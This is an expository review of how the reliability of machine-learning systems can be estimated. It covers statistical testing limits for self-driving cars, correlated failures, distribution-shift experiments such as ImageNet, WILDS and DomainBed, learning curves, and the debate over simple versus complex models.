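Real failures often come in runs. A car that drives into fog may make a dozen mistakes in a row, and a program may keep failing after one error has corrupted its memory. When outcomes cluster this way, each failure-free trial provides less evidence of reliability. If every 20 successive trials shared one outcome, a one-in-1,000 claim would need 59,900 trials instead of 2,995.

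An assessor rarely knows how strongly test outcomes depend on each other, and Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, show that this doubt can eventually cause further clean tests to lower confidence. Their assessor starts out 75% confident that a safety system fails on at most one demand in 100,000, wants to claim at most one in 10,000, and gives some probability to successive outcomes being positively correlated. Clean tests raise the assessor's confidence in the claim at first, but after enough of them it begins to fall. If outcomes were independent, even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would almost certainly fail at least once in ten million. But if all the tests share one outcome, perhaps because they are all too easy or because the checking program overlooks failures, ten million successes are no more surprising than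 one. A longer clean run therefore makes it more plausible that the tests share one outcome.

An isolated failure can therefore strengthen the case for the system's reliability in the long run, because it is evidence that failures do not always cluster. The decline also disappears if the system may be free of faults, as a simple reactor shutdown system might be. Salako and Zhao do not expect that of driving software that relies on machine learning.

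Because the failure rate depends on the mix of cases, testers need cases in the same proportions as in use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) calls this requirement new compared with conventional software testing. For example, a car might fail on one drive in 10,000 in dry weather and one in 100 in heavy rain. It would then fail on about 1.1 drives in 10,000 in a test where 0.1% of drives are in heavy rain, but on about six in 10,000 in a town where 5% are.

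A test can support only a limited claim if the system will meet kinds of cases that the test did not contain. If these make up a share q of the cases in use, the upper bound on the overall failure rate after n clean trials is roughly 3/n + q. If q is one in 10,000, even billions of clean trials can't support a claim of a failure rate below one in 10,000. A claim of one failure in a billion requires q to be below one in a billion, but nobody knows q in open-ended settings.

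Earlier trials may no longer count after a software update. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair may add a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the system. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, evidence stops being valid when the model, the documents it consults or its tools change. If RAND's fleet of 100 cars were updated every month, applying this strictly would leave at most 1.8 million miles of evidence for the current version. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its death rate would then be about 150 times the human rate.

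### Counting what the developer already knows

Throwing away all earlier evidence is wasteful when a new version closely resembles the old one, and it ignores what developers learn about a car while designing it. Bayesian statistics can combine such knowledge with test results, but the standard method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which no assessor can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. The method then finds the probability distribution that fits this belief and is least favourable to the claim.

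Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to RAND's problem. The claim is that the car's death rate is at most the human rate, p, and the goal, ε, is a hundredth of that rate. In the worst case, the 90% belief sits exactly at ε and the remaining 10% just above p. After n miles without a death, confidence in the claim is then:

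0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

This reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the goal is met needs 476 million.

Most of the reduction in required miles comes from the assessor's starting belief. The 69 million miles raise confidence only from 90% to 95%, and reaching 99% would take about 222 million. The result is also sensitive to a single death. For a stricter bound of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles, the same formula requires 186 million miles without a death, but Zhao and colleagues calculate that 3.9 billion are needed if one occurs. A death would be very unlikely if the car were as safe as the assessor hoped, so even one is strong evidence against that belief.

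The method also gives partial credit for evidence from another city or an earlier version. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city and the company wants to make the same claim in a second. If the assessor is certain that the car is at least as safe there, the car needs no more driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is more than the first city required because the assessor had a strong belief about the car's safety in the first city, but has only the weaker belief that it is no worse in the second. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, made a similar calculation for a car moving from winter to summer driving in the same city. At 90% confidence that summer was no worse, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones.

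The initial 90% is hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A developer's track record is another possible source, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it justifies little confidence. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an assessor who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a (n + 1)/(n + 2) probability of success. To reach 90%, the assessor needs eight earlier systems that all met the same target. A new kind of car cannot supply such a record, though old products with many copies in service might.

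Some statisticians object to the deliberate pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because a cautious bound can backfire in later calculations. Zhao and colleagues partly agree. They show that the worst-case belief for one question, such as whether the death rate is below a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as what the average death rate will be. They therefore derive a new worst case for each question.

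### Faster tests, simulation and near misses

Systems that receive inputs infrequently can be tested faster than they run in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they would see the first failure at the one-in-a-billion level after 1.3 years on average. A flight controller that handles ten inputs a second already runs at that speed, so its testing can't be shortened this way. A scan-reading model can process a year's work in hours, but each test needs a new patient and a correct diagnosis, which faster computers can't provide.

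Manufacturers save time by testing mechanical parts under extra heat or load, since a part that survives heavy stress should also survive normal stress. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* proposes similar tests for AI, such as altered inputs, injected errors and harsher environments. These tests are good at finding faults but are much weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under high levels of a measurable stress. For example, a self-driving car that detects pedestrians in a thousand distorted images may still miss a pedestrian in an unusual pose in an undistorted image.

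Testers can also include dangerous situations more often than they occur in use and then correct for this, a technique called importance sampling. They weight each failure by the situation's frequency in use divided by its frequency in the test. Suppose a child runs into the road on one drive in 10,000. If a car handles 3,000 such scenes without a failure, its failure rate in them is below about one in 1,000, so they contribute less than one failure in ten million drives. Establishing the same limit through ordinary driving would take 30 million drives.

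This works only if the testers know how often the scene occurs. If the scene is ten times more common than they assumed, so are the failures in it. They also need separate evidence that the other 9,999 drives are safe, and a scene that nobody thought of gets no tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) partly addresses this for conventional programs by combining random sampling with program analysis, so that testers need fewer runs where analysis can determine the result for whole groups of inputs. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2020 that engineers still could not prove the design of a learned component correct.

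Simulation supplies billions of miles cheaply and can include crashes that no tester would stage. But driving without failure in simulation bounds only the failure rate in the simulator. If one real situation in a million differs from the simulation in a way that matters, the bound on the real failure rate cannot fall below one in a million. Zhao and colleagues therefore use simulation to strengthen the assessor's initial confidence, but do not count simulated miles as real ones.

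Near misses and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so testers can measure them in a reasonable time. To estimate a death rate from them, testers need to know how many occur for each death. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes per death, but a car with fast reactions and occasional blind spots could have few crashes and a higher share of fatal ones. Companies also count disengagements, which are times when a human takes over from the software. A company can reduce this count by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Zhao and colleagues reject basing safety claims on extrapolated disengagement trends.

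The logs may lack details that an assessor needs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides when a car should intervene. If the monitor's log records failures without separating false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Near misses are also hard to label, because when a car brakes and nothing happens, investigators have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

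### Backups that fail together

Combining several moderately reliable components can produce a very low failure rate if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli describe three programs, written by separate teams, that vote on every output. The system fails only if at least two of them fail at once. If each program fails independently with probability p, the system fails with probability about 3p². When p is one in a million, the system's failure rate is three in a trillion per run, or about one in 100 million per hour at one run a second. Testers can verify a rate of one in a million for each program, so the calculation seems to avoid the impossible test.

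Calculating a system's failure rate from component figures depends entirely on the assumption that the components fail independently. Without that assumption, the same figures allow a system failure rate anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson that Butler and Finelli cite, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, with an average failure rate of 0.07%. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

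Littlewood and Strigini explain why this can happen even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the other version is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two versions fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each version then has a failure rate of one in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one in a million. But both fail on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, which is one in 10,000, a hundred times the multiplied rate.

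Two learned components have further reasons to fail together. They may have learned from the same data, with the same gaps and misleading clues, and an input unlike anything in that data is likely to be hard for both. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which AI agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their individual reliabilities was invalid. Different training data and sensors should make joint failures less common, but developers have to measure how often they still happen, and for very rare failures measuring this takes as long as the original test. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours, a test could run for 100 years without a joint failure. An analyst who took that as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

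*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design for which multiplying probabilities can be valid. One channel is complex and sometimes fails. The other is simple enough that engineers can hope to show it has no faults. The chance that both fail on a given demand is then at most the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second contains any fault. A hard input makes the first channel more likely to fail, but it cannot change whether the second contains a fault. If the first fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor sees a 1% chance that the second contains a fault, the product is one in 100,000. The assessor's doubts about the two channels must also be unrelated, which they are not if both channels might rest on the same mistaken specification.

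A learned component can be the complex channel in this design but not the simple one. In a car, the simple channel might be an emergency brake that activates whenever a distance sensor detects an obstacle, though it won't stop the car for obstacles the sensor misses. No comparably simple rule can check whether a scan shows a disease, so the usual backup is a doctor, who, like the model, will find the faintest signs hardest to see.

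## Laboratory experiments on changed data

Theory sets few limits on how badly a model can do on data from a new source, so researchers measure its performance by experiment. They train a model on one source, test it on a different one and compare the scores. Accuracy usually falls, often by ten points or more. Depending on the kind of change, a model's ordinary test score may predict the new score closely or hardly at all. Training on far more varied data has largely removed some failures, such as those on blurred or noisy pictures, but others remain.

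### Separating a shift from a harder test

A lower score on new data can simply mean that the new cases are harder. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, give the example of a model that finds ears of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded ears are harder to tell apart. A model trained on European fields might therefore score lower in North America even if training on North American fields would not have helped.

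To separate the effect of the shift from that of harder test photographs, Koh and colleagues kept the test photographs fixed and changed the training data. A model whose training included other photographs from the test regions scored 63.3%, and a model trained without them scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point gap therefore comes from the shift. This control needs plenty of labelled data from the new source, which researchers often lack. Many experiments instead compare scores on held-out data from the old source with scores on data from the new one, so their results mix the two effects.

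### ImageNet rebuilt

ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers used for most of a decade to compare image classifiers. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set as similar to the original as they could. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to select the ones that matched each category. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories.

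Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%, so its error rate rose from 17% to 28%. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet a simple formula described the drop:

new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

Chance cannot explain this, because it moves a score on 10,000 test images by about one point at most. The results also count against test-set reuse as the cause. Researchers had tuned their models on the same test images for years, so later models, which had been through more rounds of tuning, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less than earlier ones, which is why the slope in the formula is above 1.

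That left some small difference between the old and new pictures. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who had picked each photograph as a match for its category, and used it to build three test sets from the same pool. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set that matched the original's pick rates, 3.2 points lower on the set where at least 70% of workers had picked each photograph, and 2.1 points higher on the set of most frequently picked photographs. The researchers checked the labels in all three sets, so a detail of data cleaning moved accuracy by about 14 points. In a small check on CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new pictures as on the old.

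The model that did better on the original test also did better on a careful copy of it, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between two models. But error rates on the two tests were very different, so the results are less useful for estimating how often a model will be wrong.

### Shortcuts

A model can pass a held-out test using a rule that works only on data like its training data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a rule a shortcut and demonstrate it with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network trained on these pictures did well on new ones with the same layout. When the researchers changed the positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell the shapes apart by position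 alone.

A network could have passed the held-out test by judging shape, judging position, or counting white pixels, which would work because the moons were smaller. A test with the same layout cannot show which rule the network uses. Randomizing the positions exposes the position rule, and randomizing the sizes exposes pixel counting, but researchers have to think of each test first.

Photographs contain many such shortcuts. Cows usually stand on grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass and then miss a cow on a beach. Some medical models have learned to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* measured this effect in a 2025 experiment with buses and trucks. When the researchers strengthened the link between colour and vehicle type in the training data, the score for trucks rose by 4.2%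 on pictures with the same link but fell by 21% on pictures without it.

In such cases, improving a model's performance on the old data worsens its performance on the new data. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because most of the additional photographs also show cows on grass.

### Equal scores, different models

Every network trained on those stars and moons would probably fail in the same way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied failures that instead depend on chance. A number called the seed determines the random parameters from which training starts. The researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image network on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and then ran stress tests, which check a model on deliberately altered or unusual inputs. They did the same with 30 copies of a larger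 network already trained on about 300 million pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | Standard network | Larger pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
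| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary pictures. On pixelated ones, their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely predicted which copies would do better on pixelated ones. Pretraining raised average accuracy in every test, but it also increased the differences between seeds on pictures with altered contrast.

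D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on a held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. They found this problem in language models and in a model that reads eye scans, which they tested on images from a type of camera absent from its training data. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, similarly found that ordinary accuracy, robustness to shifts and three other measures of reliability were largely independent of one another across more than 500 models.

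Underspecification is easier to fix than a shortcut that raises ordinary accuracy. A developer may be able to train several copies of a model and keep one that passes the stress tests, without losing ordinary accuracy. But this helps only with the changes that the stress tests cover.

### Real-world shifts and special training methods

Pixelated pictures are easy to produce but are a poor substitute for data from a new hospital or country. For WILDS, Koh and colleagues therefore assembled ten datasets with shifts that arise in practice, and tried three training methods designed to cope with them. One method makes a network's internal features statistically similar across sources, another looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every source, and the third gives extra weight to the group with the highest loss. The table shows six of the ten datasets.

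| Task and shift | Score without the shift | Score with the shift | Best special method, with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Tumour tissue, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Toxic comments, worst-served group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 70.0 |
| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Review ratings, worst-served tenth of new reviewers | 71.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
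| Code completion, new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 |

The scores are percentages correct, except for animal species, where the score balances missed animals against false identifications. For comments and reviews, the score without the shift is the average over everyone. Shifts can also compound one another. In the satellite task, scores differed between regions only when the pictures came from later years.

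The special methods helped substantially only in detecting toxic comments. There, the group with the lowest accuracy was a small minority in the training data, so giving it more weight helped. Even so, accuracy for that group stayed 22 points below the average for all comments.

These datasets can't show how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues selected them for their large drops. They left out datasets where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects on the road in different places. In data on police stops in New York, a model did much worse for some racial groups and locations, but training it specifically on those groups did not help. The researchers suspect the records for those groups were noisier.

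Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already reached a similar conclusion about special training methods. They built DomainBed, a test bed with seven image collections, each containing several sources, such as photographs and cartoons. They hid one source at a time, trained on the rest and compared eight special methods with ordinary training, using 45,900 networks in total. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden sources, and the best special method averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever of three procedures they used to choose its settings.

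Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that ordinary training beat the published results of special methods on the four collections where they compared the two. They credit larger networks, more varied alterations of the training pictures and careful tuning. Special methods may therefore have seemed better partly because they were compared with weak versions of ordinary training.

The procedure for choosing settings mattered most on a collection of coloured handwritten digits in which colour is a misleading clue. When the researchers chose settings using data from the training sources, a method that looks for stable features scored 51.8%, against 52.0% for ordinary training. When they used labelled data from the hidden source, it scored 70.2%, against 58.5%. The method could find a better rule, but the researchers needed labels from the hidden source to identify it.

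A more recent method achieves more with unlabelled data. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses a few unlabelled examples from the new source to prepare a model for a range of plausible new distributions. It improved accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9% on bird pictures with misleading backgrounds and by 49.5% on a collection of faces. These tests contain a strong shortcut that their designers either added or identified in advance. The gains show that a method can overcome the type of shortcut it was designed for, but not that it can cope with whatever changes at a new site.

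### When an ordinary score predicts a new one

Recht's finding that models keep their rankings also held for many kinds of changed data besides rebuilt test sets. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on new data against its ordinary accuracy. For many changes in the data, the points fell almost exactly on a line. R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet, 0.990 for pictures with artificial fog and 0.984 for later satellite pictures. The fit was looser for animal photographs from new cameras, at 0.88 for pretrained models and 0.54 for the rest. Old statistical methods fell on the same lines as deep networks. More training data from the same source moved a model along the line but not above it.

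Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Each picture has a difficulty, each network has a skill s, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, a network's accuracy is:

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If σ is 1 and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average, a network with 80% accuracy drops to 69%, and one with 95% drops to 90%. The value inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every network, so the ranking stays the same, and stronger networks lose fewer percentage points.

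This model assumes that a picture that is hard for one network is hard for all of them. That assumption fails for the tissue samples in WILDS, where hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored from about 50%, the level expected from guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Ordinary accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy on pictures with random noise added separately to each pixel, with an R² of 0.44. When the noise instead varied across the picture as real pictures do, R² rose to 0.93. A plausible reason is that independent noise creates patterns that real pictures almost never contain, so training did little to determine how each model would respond to them.

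Models with higher ordinary accuracy can even do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports this pattern in real-world datasets too.

Accuracy on the line and underspecification conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different sets of models. Miller and colleagues compared models ranging from weak to strong. Across that range, accuracy on the original data can closely predict accuracy on changed data even if equally accurate models differ slightly. D'Amour and colleagues looked for differences only among equally accurate models. On objects in unusual settings, copies of their standard network differed by a fraction of a percentage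 point, while the larger network scored 26 points higher.

The line fits best when the task stays the same but gets somewhat harder, as with newly collected pictures, fog or later satellite images. Underspecification matters most when the shift changes something the old data left open, such as tissue stain, pixel noise or the type of camera. Training on several sources may reduce the problem. In most WILDS datasets, which include many sources, repeated training runs varied only slightly more on new data (2.6 points on average) than on old data (2.0).

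When the line holds for accuracy, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line. Agreement can be measured without labels, so a developer who knew that the line held would not need labels from the new source. But *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that when the data contain shortcuts, agreement stays higher than the accuracy it should predict. Two models that rely on the same shortcut can agree on the same wrong answer. A developer cannot tell from agreement alone whether the line holds.

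### Reused tests and leaked data

Reusing a test set makes models depend on the test data, but this did little visible harm on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues suggest this may be because researchers mostly act on clear improvements in a score, which reveal little about individual test images, or because standard training produces models so similar that few score higher by luck. Their experiment can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, and it covers only these two image collections.

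Leakage, where test cases or close copies of them end up in the training data, is a more direct problem. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the test questions and gets 60% of the rest right. It will score 68%, and a larger test with the same share of leaked questions will inflate its score just as much. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found a subtle form of leakage in a popular test on rotated handwritten digits. The usual version showed the same 1,000 digits at every angle, so the training data contained each test digit at other angles. They used different digits for each angle.

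Pretraining makes leakage harder to exclude. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DomainBed's rules don't properly address pretrained networks. Such a network may already have learned from pictures like those in the hidden source. If so, its score can still be a fair estimate of its performance on similar pictures, but it isn't evidence of how the network performs on unfamiliar ones.

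### What broader training has solved

This problem now affects ImageNet-C, long the standard test of robustness to blur, noise, bad weather and compression. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that LAION, a huge web collection on which developers train image models, contains pictures with similar flaws. Recent models do well on ImageNet-C, and their scores have levelled off. Broader training data has largely solved the problem of blurry photographs for users, whether or not the models have become better at handling unfamiliar images.

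To test models on unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear even on the web. One rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Average accuracy across 58 models was much lower than on ImageNet-C, and accuracy varied widely. They also showed the pictures to 19 people in a laboratory, with each picture visible for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best people. People had clearly outperformed models in earlier experiments of this type, so this result is strong evidence against the view that networks always fail on unfamiliar inputs. The result applies to recognising common objects in 16 broad categories, such as dogs and boats.

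Results from 2026 suggest that pretraining often raises performance on both old and new data more than it narrows the gap between them. *nnFoundation* (2026) pretrained a network on a large, varied collection of 3D medical scans, trained it further on one dataset and tested it on another with different scanners and patients. It measured performance with the Dice score, which compares a model's outline with the correct one, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Without pretraining, the network scored 70.4 on the new data and kept 87.4% of its ordinary performance. Pretraining added 4.5 points to the score but only 1.4% to the share kept, so the network still lost about a ninth of its performance.

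Models pretrained on tables of records also scored lower after a shift in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which tested predictions of childhood lead exposure, credit risk and voting. The drop was largest for lead exposure, where the shift was between socioeconomic groups, and smallest for voting, where it was between regions. Models pretrained on real tables tended to score higher after a shift than those pretrained on synthetic ones, but their scores fell by at least as much.

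Pretraining seems to close a gap only if the extra data contain the variation that matters. In Miller's experiments, pretraining on ImageNet changed the relation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data for animal photographs but not for satellite pictures. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet helps with a new wildlife camera because it shows animals and scenery from many angles, whereas satellite pictures are always taken from directly above.

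Models have continued to rely on shortcuts even when trained on much larger datasets. In 2025, the best score by a large model that handles both pictures and text was 37.9% on *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, a test built around misleading associations, although the models tested had already trained on vast collections of data. Models have improved since. For language models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) identifies very long inputs and conversations with many turns as shifts that still cause trouble. *From Approximation to Emergence* also lists new laws, new software tools and changes in the goal itself, none of which a fixed set of old questions can include.

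### Changes nobody thought to simulate

In every laboratory experiment, researchers choose what to change in the data, and success on those changes may not carry over to others. Koh and colleagues cite models that withstand corrupted images but not newly collected ones, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite pictures. The company with the scan-reading model could test it on blurred, rotated and darkened scans, but those tests would be little help in predicting how the model will read scans from the next hospital if patients there have a new kind of implant.

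Running more of these experiments doesn't produce a failure rate either, because twenty simulated shifts are not a random sample of the changes that will happen. A developer can report that a model worked under all twenty, but cannot infer how likely it is to work under the next change. Fixed datasets also leave out changes that the system itself causes, such as the price rises that followed the rail-ticket model's advice.

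Even after a shift, its cause can be hard to find. Recht and colleagues had both the old and new ImageNet pictures and knew that workers had picked the harder ones less often, but they could not tell whether the difficulty came from object size, pose, photo filters or something else.

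## Experiments with few training examples

Most of the experiments on changed data started with thousands of labelled examples or more. A developer in a data-poor setting first has to decide how many cases to collect and what kind of model to train on them. Early results can be used to estimate how many cases are needed, but the estimate applies only to average cases from the same source. The evidence is mixed on the common advice to use simple models where data are scarce and conditions change. On small tables of data, the best results now often come from large networks pretrained on other data.

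### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's performance changes with the number of training examples. To draw one, researchers train the same type of model on, say, 5, 10, 20 and 50 cases, repeat each step with different random selections, and score every model on held-out data. Performance usually rises quickly and then levels off. Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*, described this shape for chest X-rays with a power law:

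AUROC(n) = α − β / n^γ

AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Here n is the number of training patients with the disease, α is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and β and γ set how far below the ceiling it starts and how fast it rises. Solving for n gives the number of cases needed to reach a target:

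n = ( β / (α − target) )^(1/γ)

If α is 0.95 and β and γ are both 0.5, an AUROC of 0.90 takes 100 cases.

The ceiling is hard to estimate from a few early points. The curve 0.90 − 0.76/n^0.92 never reaches 0.90, yet between 5 and 50 cases it stays within 0.02 of the first curve, a difference that noise could easily hide.

Nechaev and colleagues fitted such curves to results from at most 50 positive cases, for 21 findings and four pretrained image models. The estimated number of cases needed for an AUROC of 0.90 ranged from eight to over a million. On average, the extrapolations became more accurate as the fits included more cases, up to about 50 to 100, but individual forecasts could still be wrong. For collapsed lung tissue, one model's curve reached 0.90 at 67 cases, but the model scored only 0.81 after training on all available cases. There were probably far more than 67 of these, since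 the finding is common.

Some learning curves don't have this shape. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) plotted curves for 28 methods on 265 tabular datasets. In about 14% of the curves, performance either fell at some point as data were added or departed from the usual pattern of diminishing returns. The figure was 28% for a basic neural network and 2% for gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Standard formulas fit these irregular curves badly. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) also describes the accuracy of extrapolation as variable, and cites better results when similar outside data are added to the pilot sample.

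### Rare cases on an average curve

A system can fail on the most important cases even when its learning curve is smooth. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) explains the shape of learning curves by how often each kind of case occurs. Suppose a system handles a kind of case correctly once it has seen one example. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, the share of new cases that belong to unseen kinds after D examples is about e^(−D/1000), which is below 0.01% after 10,000 examples. Real frequencies are usually far less equal. If the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/k², the unseen share falls only in proportion to 1/√D, and is about 0.7% after 10,000 examples and 0.07% after a million.

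With 10,000 training examples, this system is 99.3% accurate, and all its errors are on kinds of cases absent from its training data. The learning curve shows the average accuracy correctly, but if those kinds of cases are ten times more common at another hospital, the error rate there will be nearly 7%.

Researchers can draw a separate curve for a known rare condition, as Nechaev and colleagues did for each finding, but that curve counts only patients with the condition. The dangerous condition at the invented hospital affects one patient in 100, so if the curve forecast that a model would need 2,500 positive cases, the hospital would have to scan 250,000 patients. Like a held-out score, the forecast would apply only to that hospital, and researchers cannot make one for a disease that has not yet appeared.

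### The case for simpler models

Simple models should do better with little data, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in a small sample and a model with many input features has more possible shortcuts. *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) adds that old data lose their value as conditions change, so in medicine and finance a developer may never collect enough current data for a complex model. The paper supports this argument with two experiments and a survey.

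In the first experiment, Lukas trained models on 75,088 loans that LendingClub issued in 2011 and 2012, and tested them on loans from the next four years. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, had the highest AUROC on the training period, at 0.720, but fell by 0.039 to 0.681 by 2015–2016. Boosted trees started at a similar AUROC and lost 0.020. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, used eight features such as income and credit score and gained 0.020 over the same time.

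The logistic regression's lowest score in any period was 0.674, so after that gain it must have scored at least 0.694 in 2015–2016, which means it ranked the newest loans better than the transformer did. The boosted trees probably did about as well.

The second experiment was on predicting deaths in intensive care, using data from 68,546 stays at a Boston hospital. Lukas trained a neural network on all available numerical features and a logistic regression on nine that experts had chosen.

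| Model | 2008–2014 (training) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |

The network ranked patients better than the logistic regression in both later periods, by 0.024 and 0.021. Lukas still favors the logistic regression, because its score hardly changed while the network's fell by 0.194. A smaller drop is a poor measure of success on its own, since a model that gave every patient the same risk would score 0.5 in every period and show no drop at all.

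The network's drop is also measured from its training score, which was raised by whatever it had memorised about those patients. If it had scored 0.78 on held-out patients from 2008–2014, about 0.17 of the drop would be overfitting and only 0.02 would come from changed conditions. Lukas is right that stability has some value, because a hospital that knew only the two training scores would have predicted the logistic regression's later performance almost exactly and greatly overestimated the network's. An ordinary held-out test would probably have corrected most of that overestimate.

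Neither dataset was small. Lukas estimates that intensive-care data remain useful for about three years, during which the hospital would collect some 21,000 usable stays. His rule of 100 examples per important variable requires only about 1,200. He argues that changing conditions raise this requirement, but he has not measured by how much. His experiments therefore test models under changing conditions but provide little evidence about how they perform with scarce data.

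### Fifteen domains and two scoring rules

Lukas's survey compares simple and complex models in 15 domains, using a score from 0 to 5 that he calls the Regime Index. A domain gets up to one point for each of five problems: its patterns change within a few years, models do not transfer between sites, there are fewer than 100 examples per important variable, the labels are unreliable, and no firm causal laws are known. Simple models are expected to do better in domains that score 3 or more, and complex models in those that score 0 or 1. The index matched the better-performing type of model in 13 of the 15 domains.

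However, the rule for choosing the winner differs between the two groups. In domains with high scores, the model with the smaller drop wins, even if the other is more accurate on new data, while in domains with low scores the more accurate model wins. If the model with the better result on new data wins in every domain, Lukas's figures give 11 matches, one tie and three mismatches (intensive care, income prediction and psychiatric deterioration).

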